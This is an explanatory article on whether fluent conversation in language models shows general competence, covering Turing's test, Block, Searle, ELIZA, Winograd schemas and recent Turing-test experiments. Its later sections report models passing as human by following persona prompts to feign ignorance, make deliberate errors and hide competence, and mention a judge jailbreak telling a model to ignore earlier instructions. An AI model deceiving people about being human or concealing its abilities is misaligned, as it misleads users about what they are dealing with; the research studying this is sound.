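# Fluent conversation and general competence in language models

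## What do fluency and competence mean in a language model?

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters) that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. By the early 2020s these systems could hold a conversation in prose that readers struggled to tell from a person's, yet they also invented facts and made mistakes on tasks that a schoolchild could do. For decades many people had expected a machine that talked well to think well too. These uneven results gave researchers a reason to distinguish fluency from competence, which people tend not to separate in everyday speech.

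### How a language model produces text

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. Take the words "The capital city of the Netherlands is", an example that van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, discuss. The model's output might look like this (the figures are illustrative and come from no real model):

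| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.91 |
| The | 0.03 |
| located | 0.02 |
| a | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.03 |

"The" is in the table because the sentence could continue with "The Hague", where the Dutch government sits. A program picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "Amsterdam", the new table covers what might come next, such as a full stop. Repeating this several hundred times produces an essay. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

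The probabilities come initially from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers take an enormous body of human text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. They score each prediction with a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the model in the table, the penalty is about 0.09 if the next word was "Amsterdam" and about 3.5 if it was "The". An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole body of text.

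*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models are trained to produce plausible continuations of text, whether or not the resulting claims are correct. After "The capital of the Netherlands is", a model gives "Amsterdam" the highest probability because people usually write it there, and what people write about capital cities is usually true.

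A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with a second exam question instead of an answer. In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies, on people's preferences between rival replies, and on rewards for tasks whose answers a program can check. They rely mainly on rewards of that last kind to make reasoning-trained models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training changes the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, but the finished assistant still produces its reply one token at a time.

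### Fluency, general competence and decoupling

Fluency is the ability to produce grammatical, natural and fitting text or conversation. General competence is the ability to perform many kinds of task correctly, including unfamiliar ones. A chatbot that answers a tax question in clear, courteous English is fluent, but its answer shows competence only if it gets the tax law right. The two abilities overlap somewhat, since a model can hardly give a fitting reply without some understanding of the question.

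The claim that fluency and competence have decoupled means only that a high level of one does not guarantee a similar level of the other. A model that writes like a good journalist may not check facts like one, and a model that solves hard problems may explain its solutions poorly. The two can still be correlated, even strongly, and a single model can have plenty of both. The claim would be false if a dependable rule linked them, for example if every system above a certain level of fluency also reached a matching level of competence.

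Language models show jaggedness, meaning they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar or easier to people. Speaking of a "level" of competence is therefore a simplification. Within conversation, for example, Mahowald and colleagues report that models trained on human feedback had become good at interpreting metaphors and polite deceits but remained limited in understanding sarcasm and completing jokes.

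Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of cognitive ability. Definitions of AGI differ on whether the system must match a typical adult or outperform most professionals, and on whether physical work counts, but most require breadth. A program that proved theorems at expert level but couldn't reliably manage a calendar would meet almost none of them.

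### Formal and functional linguistic competence

Mahowald and colleagues, a group of linguists and cognitive scientists, make a related distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing which strings could be words (*blick* could be an English word, *bnick* could not) and how words combine into sentences. For example, English speakers say "the dogs in the bedroom are asleep", even though the noun nearest the verb is singular, and they accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to reason, state facts and reach goals in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and Mahowald and colleagues concentrate on formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and keeping track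 of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds.

One of their examples shows the difference between fluency and competence: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but the second refers to a dog that the first has ruled out, as anyone keeping track of what Arthur owns would notice. Language models made mistakes of this kind, which people seldom make. A subtler case is the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models could recognise its correct form and still have trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too.

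Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way those meanings combine, as formal competence, and general knowledge about the things words refer to as functional competence. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object that the line between the two is blurred here. They have a point, since it is hard to say where knowing the word "lemon" stops and knowing about lemons begins. But the distinction still holds so long as there are clear cases on both sides, and Arthur's dog is one.

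Formal competence is the core of fluency, and functional competence is the part of general competence that shows in the use of language. But a fluent conversation also needs tact and relevance, and general competence includes abilities that have little to do with wording, such as finishing a long piece of work.

Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to correct two mistakes. Enthusiasts reason that a system good at language must be good at thought, and some critics reason that a system bad at thought must be a bad model of language. These claims are logically equivalent, so one fluent system that reasons badly refutes both. In early 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had come near human level in formal competence in English but that their functional competence was still patchy. The judgement about functional competence is dated because it predates reasoning-trained models,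 but the distinction does not depend on it. A fluent machine that reasons badly does not show whether competence can exist without fluency, and the best evidence on that question comes from people.

### What brains and brain damage show

Neuroscientists use functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, to find a person's language network, a set of connected areas usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond more strongly when the person reads sentences than when they read strings of made-up words. Researchers then measure activity in the same areas during other tasks. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review of two decades of such work, reports that the network is largely inactive during mathematics, formal logic, demanding memory tasks, reading computer code and reasoning about what other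 people believe. Those tasks rely on other areas, including the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult problems, and a group of areas that responds when people think about other minds.

Brain scans of healthy people show which areas are active, but not what a person could do without them. Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, provides better evidence of this. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly produce or follow a sentence but can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect.

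Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, applied both methods to logic, where philosophers have often suspected that thought depends on language. The researchers scanned 29 adults, 17 to 23 of whom did each task. In the rule puzzle, participants saw one list of numbers turned into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule (here, copying the last number to the front would work). In the control task, they applied a rule they had already been given. Participants also judged easy and hard syllogisms and looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns.

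The language network responded slightly more when people were finding a rule than when they were applying one, but its response to ordinary sentences was more than four times as strong. It also responded to syllogisms, as one would expect because people have to read them, but its response did not change reliably when the syllogisms or patterns were harder.

Two men with profound aphasia, aged 78 and 50, then tried the tasks that need no words. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had trouble understanding who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". One man solved 19 of 25 number rules and the other solved 39 of 40, about as well as healthy volunteers. On a standard test of pattern completion, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

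Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a small number. They explain that damage this severe is rare, and that intact logic in someone with milder aphasia would be weaker evidence, since the person might be reasoning with their remaining language. The syllogisms were too verbal for the patients, so although the pattern test requires some deduction, the evidence on pure deduction comes only from brain scans.

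The reverse condition, in which language is largely preserved but reasoning or knowledge is impaired, looks more like the language model's. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, and people with schizophrenia, whose reasoning can be impaired while their basic ability to use words and grammar stays intact. Mahowald and colleagues add semantic dementia, in which patients continue to speak but lose common knowledge, such as the colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even in tests that use pictures.

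Some studies find that patients with worse aphasia also reason worse. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring brain networks together. That explanation seems right but incomplete. If language were necessary for reasoning, the two men should have failed. They did not, and a correlation across other patients doesn't change that.

### Separate in adults, but separate from the start?

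The main objection concerns childhood. Leivada and colleagues argue that even if the two competences use different circuits in an adult, language and thought need not have developed separately in each individual. Language could be like scaffolding, which a building needs during construction but not afterwards. Some evidence supports this objection, and Mahowald and colleagues cite part of it themselves. Babies learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and children who gain access to language late are also late to reason about other people's minds. Watumull goes much further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a rejoinder to the review by Fedorenko and colleagues, and argues that language creates thoughts.

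Fedorenko and colleagues reply first that in young children the language network is already distinct from the systems for reasoning. A related result reported by ScienceBlog is even evidence against the scaffolding story. In children, the network for language and the network for thinking about minds had clearly separate patterns of connection to the rest of the brain, while in adults the patterns had become slightly alike. Their second reply is that deaf children of hearing parents, who may spend years with little or no exposure to language because nobody around them signs, can still learn mathematics, build chains of cause and effect and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, although they suffer from the lack of language and some of their reasoning develops late.

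These replies rule out the strong claim that complex thought is impossible without language, but not the weaker claim that language speeds up thought and supplies much of its material. The language network is selective for language by about age four, when children have already been talking for years. Fedorenko and colleagues list what happens in the brain between six months and three years as an open question. Kean and colleagues leave open whether children need exposure to language to learn to reason logically.

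The adult evidence is enough to support decoupling, which is a claim about what one ability guarantees about another once both can be measured. The weaker claim about childhood matters because, if language carries much of what people know, a system trained only on text might acquire much of functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues accept this and say they do not consider functional competence out of reach for language models.

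The human evidence cannot show whether the two competences are separate inside a model, because that depends on how the model itself works. The method behind that evidence also does not carry over to models that take in only text. A researcher can give a man with aphasia a puzzle made of shapes, but van Dijk and colleagues observe that every test of thought for a text-only model is also a test of language. The wording of a question may therefore contribute to a right answer or cause a wrong one. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest rewording each test item in several ways and running it many times, because they consider a single output a poor estimate of what a model can do.

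## Why was humanlike conversation expected to prove general intelligence?

The idea that conversation reveals a mind is much older than computers. In 1637 René Descartes argued in his *Discourse on the Method* that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer the sense of everything people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also thought that a machine might outdo people at some tasks but would fail at others, because reason works in every situation and a mechanical part does not. Descartes was treating open-ended conversation as a sign of general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions archival evidence that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote the paper that started the modern debate.

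### Turing's argument

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later writers simplified the game into the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

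Turing never set out a formal argument that success in this game would mean very much, but his paper contains the parts of one:

1. Typed questions and answers can reach almost any subject.
2. The judge chooses the questions, and the machine cannot know what is coming.
3. Only a machine with general ability could keep answering like a person under those conditions.
4. A machine that does keep answering like a person therefore has general ability.

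Turing wrote of "thinking", but he trusted the game because, he claimed, it could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines with "I never could write poetry." The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621. The witness then takes fifteen seconds to find a checkmate with king and rook against a lone king.

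The sum in Turing's sample dialogue is wrong by 100. He doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he expects a machine built for the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So even in his account, a good player might have to hide some of its competence.

Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase suggests a typical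 winter's day, not a special one. A student who had merely memorised the poem could hardly get through this, since each question depends on the last answer.

Turing gave much less support to the claim that only general ability could produce humanlike conversation. He mentioned a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and trusted that nobody would mistake sustained and apt answers for such a trick. This was reasonable in 1950, when the explanations for good conversation that came to mind were canned phrases, which soon run out, and something like real thought. Hardly anyone pictured a machine that learned what people tend to say next from an enormous body of human writing.

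Turing also made a forecast, which organizers of later contests often confused with the test. He believed that by about 2000 a computer with a store of roughly a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The test itself has no time limit, and it has no fixed pass mark because it compares the interrogator's errors with those in the game between a man and a woman. Judges could still be right 70% of the time about a machine that only just met the forecast, compared with 50% by guessing. Five minutes also leaves little time for the probing on which the argument depends.

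### A table, a room and a seagull

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the claim that only a generally able machine could hold a humanlike conversation. He imagined a test that lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

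This machine would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but an observer can't learn anything about the man's own ability from them.

One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. The list would then have (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he needs only a logical possibility, since his target is a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. He seems to be right about that definition, although *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the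 machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. But someone who takes good conversation only as strong evidence of intelligence can accept the example with little change to their view, because no machine that anyone meets will work by looking up whole conversations.

Block's more practical suggestion does threaten the evidence. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people might manage with a much smaller table and some conversational tricks.

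In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described the Chinese room, a thought experiment about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese characters, and by following the rules he copies out other characters, which a native speaker would accept as good answers. The man understands none of it, and Searle argues that a computer is in the same position, because a program manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese.

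Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), dismiss the Chinese room because they think it highly unlikely that a system without understanding could prescribe behaviour as complex as conversation and still fit inside the universe. That is a good reply to a system that looks up its answers in a table of conversations, but a weaker one to a compact program, since nobody has shown that such a program must understand what it processes. Turing had met an objection similar to the Chinese room from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who demanded that a machine write its sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either, and that we usually settle the matter with a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

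The dispute matters a great deal for questions about minds, but it has little bearing on the link between conversation and general competence. If the room always gave correct answers about tax law, it would be competent at tax law, whether or not anything in it understood the questions.

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test is too narrow. He imagined islanders who have seen no flying thing except seagulls and accept that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. Bats and helicopters would fail the islanders' test even though they fly. He argued that the Turing test has the same fault because it detects only human intelligence. For example, a judge could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People answer such questions using unconscious associations built up over a lifetime, and French thought that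 only something that had experienced the world as humans do could answer like them.

Turing had partly conceded this. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, so a machine might think in its own way and still lose the game. But neither his concession nor French's objection gives a reason to doubt a machine that passes. French's assumption about experience also now looks too strong, since a language model can pick up many human associations from text without having lived a human life.

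### Programs that fooled people

In practice, the problem was the judges. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Block describes the few simple techniques it needed. The program looked for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked, so it answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with a reply about "father" rather than "everybody". It swapped pronouns, turning "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It stored sentences that contained "my" and brought them up later when it found no keyword, and as a last resort it used a stock line.

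Some users took ELIZA for a person or confided in it. Levesque and colleagues attribute part of this success to the setting, since a therapist may say almost nothing except to encourage the patient, and people are very forgiving about what they accept as conversation. Block adds that ELIZA rarely fooled anyone for long who set out to explore what it could do. Turing's argument assumes a judge who explores in this way, and most of ELIZA's users had no reason to.

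Judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, knew they might be talking to a machine, but the contest still rewarded evasion. Levesque and colleagues found the transcripts full of puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, with almost no direct answers to questions. Judges had only five minutes, too little time to get past the prepared small talk. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber had already criticised the prize in 1994. In its first round, the organisers restricted each program to one topic, and the winner's was whimsical conversation, where nonsensical answers are normal. Shieber argued that a prize for something so far beyond the technology of the time would encourage such tricks and do little for research.

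Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, became the most famous case. At an event in London in 2014, 33% of the judges took it for a human after five-minute conversations, though the website Commonsense Reasoning gives the share as 30%. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They took their 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast, and the character gave judges a reason to excuse poor English and gaps in knowledge. Two-thirds of the judges still identified it as a machine, so it did badly by the standard of the imitation game itself. Language models have since done far better in more careful experiments.

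### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque and colleagues wanted a test that programs could not pass by being evasive. They used Winograd schemas, which Levesque named after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. Each contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the difference in wording changes which one it refers to. In their standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

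The pairing makes simple tricks useless. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it would average 50% on a test that used one sentence from each pair at random. The designers also excluded schemas that word associations could solve. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program can tell who "they" are just by knowing that pills are never pregnant. A good schema seemed to require knowledge about the world, such as that a large object won't fit in a small container. People get about 95% right, usually without noticing any ambiguity.

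The claim behind the test resembles Turing's. Levesque and colleagues held that anything that answered such questions correctly was very probably behaving in a way that "we would say shows thinking in people". They expected success to come from systems that store facts explicitly and reason with them, although their rules also allowed statistical methods.

The only contest, held in 2016, drew six systems, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems, many of them from children's books. Nobody won a prize, according to NYU's web page for the contest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Language models then solved the challenge within about three years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores on a set of 273 sentences rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The successful systems were pretrained models that developers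 had trained further on similar pronoun problems.

Their success did not establish common sense. Some schemas were easier than the designers had thought. About 14% of the 273 sentences could be solved through simple word associations, such as that between "roof" and "repaired". Other researchers found that scores fell significantly when they tightened the scoring, removed such clues and controlled for what the models had picked up in training. Models that chose the right noun often could not choose the right explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that these checks covered only systems with extra training on pronoun problems, and a verdict from 2022 is not evidence of what current models can do. Still, Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, were among those who concluded that it was easy to grade but not an adequate test of common sense.

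The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a February 2011 email to Davis, warning that engineers would find clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". According to Kocijan and colleagues, the designers wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine must do so too. Turing's argument makes the same assumption about conversation, but with much better reason, since a conversation, unlike a pronoun question, can turn to any subject.

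Another group of researchers tried to repair the test by making it bigger. Their dataset, WinoGrande (2019), has about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers, which they filtered to remove accidental clues. *WinoWhat (2025)* reports accuracy on it of 94% for humans, 79.1% for the best model in 2019 and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues object that many of the sentences are flawed, and they doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can test common sense. They suggest that an examiner might do better to question a system interactively about what it understands, which is close to the oral examination Turing described.

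## Have language models passed the Turing test, and what does a pass show?

Some language models have passed a version of the Turing test close to the one Turing described. In typed conversations of five or fifteen minutes, judges who knew they were talking to one person and one machine could not reliably pick out the person. The models passed when researchers gave them a persona prompt, instructions to imitate a particular human character and style. When the same models had no persona prompt, judges usually identified them as the machine. How much a pass shows about general competence depends on what the judges asked and what the prompt told the models to do.

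### Tests with one witness

The first very large Turing test was a 2023 game on the website humanornot.com. Players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model playing a character, then guessed which it was. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of players at over 1.5 million. Players guessed right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot, so the bots passed for human about 40% of the time.

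*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) gives several reasons to be careful with that figure. Players had only 20 seconds for each message, which ruled out difficult questions. Nobody was assigned only to judge, so players spent part of their time trying to show that they were human themselves. The game also had no weak program for comparison, so a bot's success might reflect either a good imitation or a bored player.

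The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran their own Turing test on a public website. They used the two-party form, in which each judge talks to a single witness, with a limit of five minutes. For comparison they included a weak program, ELIZA, the imitation therapist from 1966. Across 4,730 games, judges identified real people as human 66% of the time and mistook ELIZA for human 22% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4 the rate ranged from 6% to 49.7%, depending on the prompt, though the lowest figure comes from only 18 games. The older GPT-3.5 reached 20% at best, slightly below ELIZA.

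Jones and Bergen (2024) then tightened the design in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and limited each judge to one game. They also preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance. Judges judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

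By their rule, a system passed if judges called it human at a rate not significantly below 50%, in an experiment sensitive enough to detect ELIZA. GPT-4 met that standard, but 50% is an odd benchmark when the judge sees only one witness. Judges who could not tell people from machines might say "human" 80% of the time or 30% of the time, but they would say it equally often of both. These judges called people human 13 percentage points more often than they called GPT-4 human, a statistically significant difference. They could therefore tell GPT-4 from people, though poorly, and the paper's title is slightly overstated.

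Pass rates also vary widely with the test conditions. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-3.5 passed in 14% of its 28 games. A year later, with an adapted prompt and paid judges, it reached 50%.

### The three-party test

Turing's test had three parties: a judge and two witnesses for the judge to compare. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint, returned to this form. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in a journal in May 2026, reports the same study with a longer replication. The three-party form should be harder for a machine because the judge can compare it with an actual person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one witness is human.

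The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at their university and then repeated the experiment with 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness, in random order. The judge had a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and wrote the first message to each. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. After at most five minutes, the judge chose the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

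Two recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, played both with and without the persona prompt. Without it, they still had a basic prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human, explained the game, and listed recent news and facts the human witnesses would know, such as which psychology courses the university was offering. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, played with the basic prompt only. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, served as a check, since a judge's failure to spot GPT-4.5 would mean little if the same judge also mistook ELIZA for a human.

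They measured the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. If judges could not tell the machine from a person, it would win about half its games.

| AI witness | All games | Students | Online workers | Number of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% | 123 |
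| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% | 125 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly beat 50% in both groups. Llama with the persona beat 50% among the workers, but its 45% among the students was close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance. ELIZA fell well short of 50% in both groups, so the judges weren't simply guessing throughout, but they weren't very sharp either. If judges either recognised ELIZA or guessed at random, its win rate of 23% would mean that they guessed in nearly half of its games.

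The rule for a pass was lenient here too. A model failed only if its win rate was significantly below 50%, which is hard to establish with a small sample. Among the workers, both models passed even without the persona, GPT-4.5 with 42% of 76 games and Llama with 47% of 70. Few people would call 42% a convincing pass. GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona doesn't depend on this rule to count as a pass.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the judges were detecting a real difference between the witnesses but mistaking the machine for the human. Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person, and it fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did.

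### Fifteen minutes, and other judges

The five-minute games had a median of only eight messages, roughly four from the judge and four from the witness. For the longer test, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 Prolific workers and made every game run the full fifteen minutes. The resulting 396 games had a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of its games, Llama with a persona 56% and ELIZA 17%.

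It is unclear whether the drop from 73% to 59% came from the extra ten minutes or from GPT-5 imitating people less well than GPT-4.5, because the model and the length of the game changed together. The 73% also includes games with students, who were the better judges.

The comparison is cleaner for Llama, since the same model played in both experiments. The judges in the longer games were all Prolific workers, and against Prolific workers Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the longer ones. Its win rate in the short games was also 56% when all judges are counted. ELIZA's win rate against Prolific workers fell from 27% to 17%. Extra time may therefore have helped the judges somewhat. But if the 396 games were spread evenly over the three systems, each had about 130, and a nine-point drop for Llama could easily be chance.

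A program that relies on a few tricks should do much worse in a longer conversation. The language models did not, which is some evidence that they were not relying on prepared small talk as the Loebner Prize programs had.

Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests with very different results, in which people detected the machine more than 90% of the time, and point out that these tests used older language models. The models' age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jones and Bergen's own judges recognised ELIZA in only 77% of games and GPT-4o in 79%. The judges in the earlier tests were probably more careful or had better conditions for detecting the machine. A win rate depends on the prompt and the particular judges as well as the machine.

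### What the judges asked

Turing's imaginary judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In the five-minute games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk about daily life or personal details such as a job. Half of the games included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% the judge asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% the judge tried to find out whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game. Only 12% included a test of knowledge or reasoning, and that category covers questions about current events. (One game could fall under several headings.)

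The reasons judges gave afterwards followed the same pattern. They most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%), for example a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that they had a feeling about it.

In some ways, these judges ran the test that Turing described. They typed to two witnesses and could ask anything. They also fit Turing's 1952 remark, quoted in *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), that the jury "should not be expert about machines". But Turing's argument assumes that judges probe widely, and in about seven games out of eight the judge never tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning, so the witness could not fail on either.

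The judges' questions can reasonably be defended. By 2025, language models did arithmetic better than most people, so a hard sum was no longer a good way to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggested in 2024 that people now regard social intelligence as the human quality hardest for a machine to copy. If so, the judges' questions made sense as a way to win the game. But the same defence weakens the test as a measure of knowledge and reasoning. If questions about these abilities no longer separate people from machines, a verdict reached without them cannot provide much evidence of either.

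The evidence is mixed on which questions best help judges tell a model from a person. In the three-party games, judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore all earlier instructions). Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least useful. Jones and Bergen think this is because the training text contains so much writing about things like being in love that a model can easily imitate it. In their 2024 test, however, questions about human experiences were among the more useful. Judges who asked them were right 75% of the time, compared with 78% for questions about logic and maths.

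All of these figures are correlations, and good judges may choose better questions. The three-party study is consistent with this, since the students asked more questions about logic and maths than the workers did and were also harder to fool. But the students did better with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions probably doesn't explain much of their advantage. Students at one university may have had more in common with each other, which would help a real student to sound human.

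It is also unclear whether experts would do better. In the 2023 test, people who said they knew more about language models were slightly better judges. This effect did not appear in the 2024 test, and in the three-party study neither self-reported knowledge nor frequent chatbot use consistently helped.

### What the persona prompt told the models to do

The persona in the three-party test was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt that did best in 2023, which Jones and Bergen adapted for the 2024 test, shows such instructions in more detail. It describes someone young, a bit cheeky and very brief, who types in lowercase, hardly punctuates and often misspells words. This person finds it funny to have to defend their humanity and isn't really trying to win. They don't know much, happily admit it and are "pretty bad at math".

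Chatbots are easy to recognise by their complete sentences, perfect spelling and long, helpful answers, so part of passing the test is hiding these habits. Jones and Bergen tested the effect of mistakes by changing only the number of spelling and grammar errors that a prompt asked for. In all three comparisons, the version with more errors had the higher pass rate (24% against 20%, 50% against 35%, and 39% against 12%), although the last figure comes from just 16 games.

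Some of the most accurate reasons judges gave in the three-party games concerned a witness's lack of knowledge. One judge chose a witness as the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know", and another because the witness had made an error. This was usually good evidence, since people don't know many of the things a language model can explain. Instructing a model to feign ignorance exploits this pattern. Turing expected a machine in his game to fake arithmetic mistakes, but he presented this as a detail of play, whereas hiding competence is a large part of how current models win.

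The persona prompt's effect on the win rate is the best single piece of evidence in these experiments about how fluency relates to general competence. GPT-4.5 has the same parameters, and so the same knowledge, with or without the prompt, yet the prompt doubled its win rate from 36% to 73%. Instructions about slang and shyness did not double its general competence, so something else must have raised the win rate. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges, which also shows that the test does not measure general competence.

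Playing a part well is also an ability, and a prompt can bring it out. ELIZA could have done nothing with a persona prompt, and in 2023 GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 when given the same one. But the models' performance also depended on people's work on the prompts. For the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen set up 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and they used transcripts and verdicts to revise the best prompt before using it again. The persona for the three-party test came from a trial of five prompts on seven models.

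In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. The basic prompt gave the models the aim but not the method, and they mostly kept writing like assistants. Human witnesses don't face this problem because acting naturally is enough. It is unclear whether newer models would invent a good persona themselves, since GPT-5 also had a persona prompt when it scored 59%.

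### What a pass is evidence of

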